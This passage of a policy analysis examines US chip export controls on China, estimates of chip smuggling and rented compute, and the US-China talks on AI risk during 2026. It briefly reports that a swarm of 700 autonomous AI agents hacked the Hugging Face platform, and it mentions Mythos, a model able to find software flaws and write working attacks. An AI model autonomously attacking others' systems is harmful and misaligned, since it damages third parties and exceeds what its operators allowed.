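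The listing may achieve little, because Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier and a new shell company is cheap to set up. It does block resellers, and *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that listed firms struggle to get spare parts and updates for their existing equipment. The dispute in Washington has been about the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months and that "commerce has the pen." Axios reported that he confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it at the White House, which Commerce denies.

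Congress may go further. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also contains language on remote access.
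- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules. McGuire says it would ban exports to China of all ASML's DUV immersion machines, the most advanced kind of DUV tool. Negotiators softened the part on servicing, so ASML could still maintain restricted machines in China with American permission.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sold abroad.

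Nanos and colleagues also list a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, among those on the way. None of these bills had become law by December 5, but McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. Beijing has objected since July, when Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that Congress was moving to put the measures into the defense bill. Together, the measures would enact much of what Alperovitch asked for in April, though they would not ban the H200 outright.

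### How much computing power leaks

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find would be a small part of that. Two people who know a Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which Chinese companies used to move about 240,000 banned chips into China. That figure may count some of Megaspeed's chips a second time. "Almost half" is a rough estimate because any total has to combine secret shipments with private rental contracts.

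SemiAnalysis instead compares what factories ship with what data centers report. Its analysts say more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. They rely partly on private sources, but also on public trade figures, in which China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. A server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures, because Taiwan records where it ships a server and China records where the server was made.

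That by itself proves little, since ordinary servers can legally take the same route. The price is better evidence, because the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers cost that much. They estimate the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026. In the Bangkok case, $2.5 billion of servers needed 100 megawatts. At that ratio, $11 billion of servers would need about 440 megawatts. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts must come from other years, other routes or the firm's private data. Some of the $11 billion may be licensed chips.

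Rhodium Group looks ahead and compares two policies. Under the transactional one, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington shuts down smuggling and unlicensed renting and cancels the H200 licenses. On China's side, Rhodium's compute gap counts everything Chinese firms can use, including what they rent:

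| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x, up from 6x | 17x | 5x |

To double the gap from 6x to 12x without adding chips in America, enforcement would have to take away half of China's computing power. Grunewald's estimate of the share that comes from smuggled and rented chips is close to half, so the two estimates are consistent, although both depend on guesses about the same hidden trade. By 2030 China's own factories matter about as much as American policy. The gap is 5x under strict enforcement if China makes plenty of chips, and also 5x under a transactional policy if it does not. This supports Alperovitch's emphasis on chipmaking equipment. Rhodium expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

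### From a ratio to months

A simple calculation converts a compute gap into time. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power at the frontier grows g-fold a year in both countries and that the United States has R times as much as China. China reaches the present American level after t years, where g^t = R, so t = ln R / ln g. If g is 4, a gap of 6x equals a lead of 1.3 years and a gap of 12x equals 1.8. Doubling the gap adds six months, the time computing power takes to double at that rate.

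Actual growth seems to be in this range. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's installed AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. In 2024, it estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year.

| Growth per year | Value of a 6x gap | Value of a 12x gap | Time bought by doubling the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
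| 3.3x | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 4x | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 6 months |
| 5x | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 5 months |

The first row suits Rhodium's figures best because both count installed capacity. At that rate, strict enforcement would gain about a year over the transactional policy in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly, but only about five months if it grows quickly.

The calculation assumes that both countries grow at the same rate, which is not quite true in Rhodium's scenarios, where the gap changes after 2027. It also assumes that each country puts a similar share of its chips into its best model and that only computing power holds China back. The last assumption is the weakest, because a 6x gap should put Chinese models about a year and a half behind, and they are much closer. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated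 from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer delay in cybersecurity.

### Why the model gap is smaller

A country's total chip count is a poor guide to what one of its labs can do. CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, not counting smuggled or rented ones. But GPT-4 needed only about 25,000 chips to train, and the largest American training runs at the time of the analysis used about 100,000. China could gather that many for one lab while still having far fewer chips than the United States overall. CSIS expects gathering enough chips to get harder by 2030, when a single frontier model may need millions.

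Chinese labs can also copy through distillation and published research, which saves them many of the experiments that American labs had to pay for. Today's models reflect the chips their makers had some time ago, so a chip gap that widens in 2027 would show up in models later. If Moonshot's financing filings are accurate, leaked chips also help explain the three-month figure.

DeepSeek is the best-known example. It reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's modified H800s. According to CSIS, Chinese companies bought about 790,000 H800s and similar A800s before Washington banned them in 2023, so the training run used roughly one in 400 of those chips. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and the chips needed to serve users, but it shows how a lab can train a strong model with a small share of a limited national supply.

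Alperovitch has described H100s as unrestricted until recently, but the export rules of October 2022 already barred their sale to China. He was right that the H800 was legal at first. The difference matters because people often cite DeepSeek as proof that export controls fail. If DeepSeek trained on H800s, as it said, it used chips that the 2022 rules allowed. That would show that Washington set the limit too loosely in 2022, but it would be weak evidence about what a tighter limit would have done.

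Doubling the compute gap may therefore add less delay than the table shows. If the actual lag of Chinese models stays between a sixth and a third of the calculated delay, as it is now, the extra seven months would shrink to about one to three. This is a rough guess, and the fraction could rise if frontier training outgrows the chips China can gather in one place, as CSIS expects, or if American labs get better at preventing distillation.

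### What tighter rules should do

Critics of the controls can cite nearly all of the evidence above. Restricted chips reached China in large numbers, Chinese companies rented many more, and the best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones. If Huang is also right about self-reliance, the controls delay China by a few months but speed up the growth of its chip industry.

McGuire answers that the US government left enforcement largely to the companies selling the chips, and he calls the result a "massive compliance failure" inside Nvidia. The rules were also loose. More than half of the chips in CSIS's projection for China were models that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American limits, and renting chips abroad was legal until last month. So the record mostly shows the effects of a partial embargo, and nobody has yet seen what a strict one would do. But the record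 does support the critics' point that an embargo is weaker than its rules suggest if it depends on years of close enforcement. The Commerce Department took months to list a single company that four departments wanted listed.

The second part of the reply is that the value of a delay depends on how fast AI advances. According to Rhodium Group, the hawks think that full recursive self-improvement is only months away. If they are right, three months could matter enormously, but if progress remains gradual, three months is a modest commercial advantage. The same delay can therefore look decisive to Alperovitch and trivial to Huang, and better estimates of smuggling will not settle that disagreement.

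The two views predict different things about the next year. If controls mostly leak, the chips should move to new companies and to countries outside the five on the list, the trade mismatch should reappear elsewhere, and the model gap should still be about three months at the end of 2027. If the problem was weak enforcement, Chinese labs should lose much of their computing power during 2027, the price of smuggled servers should rise further, and the model gap should start to widen by the end of that year. Better chips from Huawei would narrow the gap under either view.

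Early signs suggest that enforcement is working. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused related loans. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors. But most of this happened within weeks of a scandal, when everyone involved had reason to be careful. A better test will come after February 17, when data centers that still rent to Chinese companies will need licenses and the Commerce Department will have to decide how many to grant.

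## US-China talks on AI risk and the effect of race framing

The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing power three days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where AI risk was on the agenda. Many critics of race framing would have expected the rule to spoil the meeting. They think treating AI as a contest makes both governments less careful and less able to negotiate, and they tend to see chip controls as part of the same mistake. The talks since 2024 offer a rough test of both ideas.

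### How a race could make both sides less careful

Paul Triolo, a technology-policy analyst, sets out the argument in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025. He had made a similar case earlier with Graylin, who doubts that the AI race has a finish line. Triolo does not mention Alperovitch. His targets are Biden administration officials, Washington think tanks and labs such as Anthropic. He says they believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals. He expects that belief to work roughly as follows:

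1. Neither government is willing to let the other get there first.
2. Each steers computing power to one or two favored companies, which work closely with the state and publish less.
3. Secrecy leaves each side guessing how far the other has got. A government that thinks it is losing might attack the other's data centers. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from, when it otherwise would not.
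4. Neither side wants to discuss slowing down, so joint work on safety stops.

A simple inequality captures the temptation to cut corners. Suppose that hurrying raises a country's chance of coming first by Δp and the chance of a catastrophe by Δr. G is how much better it is to come first than second, and D is the damage a catastrophe would do. Hurrying looks worthwhile if

Δp × G > Δr × D

If hurrying adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning and 1 point to the chance of a catastrophe, a government will hurry whenever it thinks the gain from winning is more than a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. But its rival can reason the same way. If both hurry, their chances of winning return to roughly where they started, and both have added to the risk of a catastrophe.

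Race framing raises G because G is only a belief about what coming second would mean, and rhetoric alone can change it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, makes a related point by distinguishing the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. The rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. Triolo also quotes a 2017 warning by Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, that a race with China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen," and complains that Amodei has since become a staunch supporter of winning that race.

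### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a writer who takes part in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, reports that the Americans talked about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese talked about American restrictions on their AI industry. Some on the American side complained that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and generalists, and that the meeting did not seriously engage with the risks of the most advanced models.

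Chip controls probably crowded out discussion of safety at Geneva, but that doesn't show that China refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted them, as critics of the controls sometimes claim. Six months later, with the controls still in force, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Official talks then stalled. Trump's administration showed little interest until April 24, 2026, when a Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda of the coming summit in Beijing. Geopolitechs attributes much of this change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could reportedly find flaws in software and quickly write working attacks on them. Washington had reasons to want China involved. If it made American labs test such models before release, Chinese labs would catch up in the meantime unless they did the same. Criminals and terrorists could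 also get similar models from China if only the United States restricted access to them.

Reports differ on what the leaders settled in Beijing in May. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. But Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that they discussed an official dialogue without formalizing it. They may have agreed in principle and left the details for later.

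By early September, both sides had more to discuss. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked the open-source AI platform Hugging Face. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the accusations groundless.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's New York headquarters on September 20. Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)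 reported that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. Economic officials led both teams, and although they are not an obvious choice for discussing software that escapes human control, they can trade concessions in other areas.

Xi arrived in Washington three days later. Looser chip controls were among his main requests, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), but there is no sign that he got them. The two governments did agree to start a regular AI dialogue, with a session in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both, along with a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

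Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, for about an hour. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in two ways, once as covering "any military decisions" made by AI and once as covering only major operations. The difference matters for drones, which could make thousands of small decisions a day. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails," but it is unclear what those would be.

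| Meeting | Result on AI risk | American chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Each side raised its own complaints | Controls of 2022 and 2023 in force |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement, at most in principle, on a new dialogue | H200 sales allowed, hardly any deliveries |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and an incident channel | Controls excluded from the talks |
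| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans to stay involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Controls tightened three days earlier |

The dialogue may be behind schedule. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next session was scheduled for November, and it is unclear whether the session took place.

### Whether chip controls block talks

Triolo wrote that American policy had blocked progress on an international safety regime and would continue to do so. The strong version of that claim now looks wrong. In September the two countries agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel even though Washington would not discuss chips, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead right after Washington tightened the rules. In Triolo's defense, a promise to share warnings is much less than a safety regime.

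Loosening the controls did not restart the talks either. Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, but AI did not return to the official agenda for more than four months. This is weak evidence, though, because Washington was the reluctant side during those months, so a concession to Beijing was unlikely to restart the talks. Beijing also turned out not to want many of the chips.

The export controls may still limit what the talks can achieve. Chinese officials often complain about them. A week before the Shenzhen summit, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) argued that Washington contradicts itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organization, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology." Triolo wanted Washington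 to build confidence by easing controls on chips used for inference, but what Beijing would give in return will remain unknown as long as the talks exclude chips.

### Whether race language does

The effect of race language is harder to test because the language has hardly changed. Officials in Washington talked about winning both while the talks were frozen and after they restarted. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He added that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition." The two countries still cooperated in 2026, which suggests that such talk does not make cooperation impossible.

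The critics' best evidence is about Chinese distrust. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. But the reporters say the phrase refers to the American wish to widen the gap with China, which is a policy as well as a way of talking. Geopolitechs likewise attributes Chinese distrust to both zero-sum framing and limits on hardware. Beijing would presumably still object to the export controls if American officials stopped calling AI a race, so politer language alone would probably not help much.

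There is better evidence that race framing affects how careful the leader is. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is," and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" This is close to what the critics predict, since he is turning down precautions to stay ahead. But it is only one president's stated reason, and he dislikes regulation for other reasons too. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he again opposed global rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

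The controls are a real grievance for Beijing and take away something Washington could trade, but they have not stopped the talks. Race language seems to matter less in the talks than in Washington, where it gives politicians a reason to reject limits on American labs.

Shared danger may matter more than either. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an incident channel requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. The Hugging Face hack is an example of how the danger crosses national lines. The company's chief executive told the Security Council that the safeguards in closed American models stopped his team from using them in its defense, so the team used an open Chinese model to fight off the American agents.

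### Whether a lead buys caution

Supporters of export controls can accept the inequality and draw the opposite conclusion from it. If the United States is far ahead, hurrying adds little to its chance of coming first, say 1 percentage point instead of 10. With the same 1-point risk of a catastrophe, hurrying is then worthwhile only if G is larger than D. A country that is far ahead can test its models for longer without much reducing its chance of coming first, whereas one that is barely ahead cannot.

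Amodei has defended a version of this since at least 2024. In an essay that year, which Triolo quotes, he proposed that democracies gain a clear, if temporary, advantage, partly by denying adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. They would then offer to share the benefits of AI, until the adversaries were better off accepting the deal than competing. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown to improve safety and warned in the same essay that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger." Eleven days later he asked the Security Council to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to build ways for governments to check each other's promises. He wants both a longer lead and talks with China, which is consistent if the lead is meant to be used up, for instance by slowing down to improve safety.

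A lead over China produces caution only if someone chooses to use it that way. Trump treats American leadership as a reason to avoid guardrails. American labs also compete with each other, and a lead over China does not change that. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent thinks the labs are responsible for what they build and can slow down whenever they like. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that his company had slowed down before and would again. If they are right, the race does not force anyone to rush, and American labs can be careful without a longer lead. But the lead still limits how long a pause can last. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so a one-year pause would use up the whole lead.

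The effect on China is also a problem for Amodei's plan. A country that is far behind gains little by hurrying but may gain a lot by stopping the leader, which is why Triolo worries about sabotage and Taiwan. A big lead also may not make Washington more willing to bargain. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers think the United States proposes guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. The events of 2026 fit that pattern fairly well, because Washington returned to talks as estimates of its lead shrank to between six and twelve months. But Mythos appeared at about the same time, so it is hard to say whether Mythos or the shrinking lead changed minds.

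### What the two sides could verify

Some doubt that arms control suits AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but checking what an advanced model can do may require access to its training data, code and weights (the numbers that make up the finished model). Without inspection, neither side could tell whether the other was keeping its word. But Chinese experts worry that joint testing would let American intelligence study their companies. Their worry has some basis, as former American officials told Chow that safety talks are valuable for the insight they would give Washington into China's progress and vulnerabilities.

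This favors agreements that both countries would want to keep even if nobody checked. One example is an agreement to warn the other side about a runaway system, which could prevent a mistaken retaliation. Bessent also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, which would reveal much less than testing each other's models. The promise on military decisions is harder to trust, because nobody outside a command center can tell whether the human in it weighed a decision or approved it without thinking.

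Even the incident channel may be of little use. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, points out that the private sector is not involved. This is a serious gap because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company, and a government would have to learn of such an incident before it could warn the other.

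### Alperovitch on AI risk

Alperovitch has said little publicly about cooperating with Beijing on AI risk, and he does not appear to have commented on the incident channel or the Shenzhen agreement. In his April 2026 testimony, he proposed no safety talks with China and did not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of AI, which fits his remark that he is no "AI doomer."

In terms of the inequality, his case is almost entirely about G. He explains at length why second place would be terrible but leaves out D, the damage a catastrophe would do. Leaving it out may be reasonable for someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, but he has not argued that it is. He also cannot simply borrow Amodei's defense of export controls, because he has not suggested using a lead to slow down.

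Still, his position does not rule out talks. He wants to avoid a war with China, and his comparison with the Cold War supports negotiation, since Washington and Moscow signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He does not oppose bargaining with Beijing in principle, and has said that he could have understood trading H200s for something like rare earths. But his proposal to license no advanced chips would commit the United States to the line Greer took in September, so American negotiators would have to offer something else.
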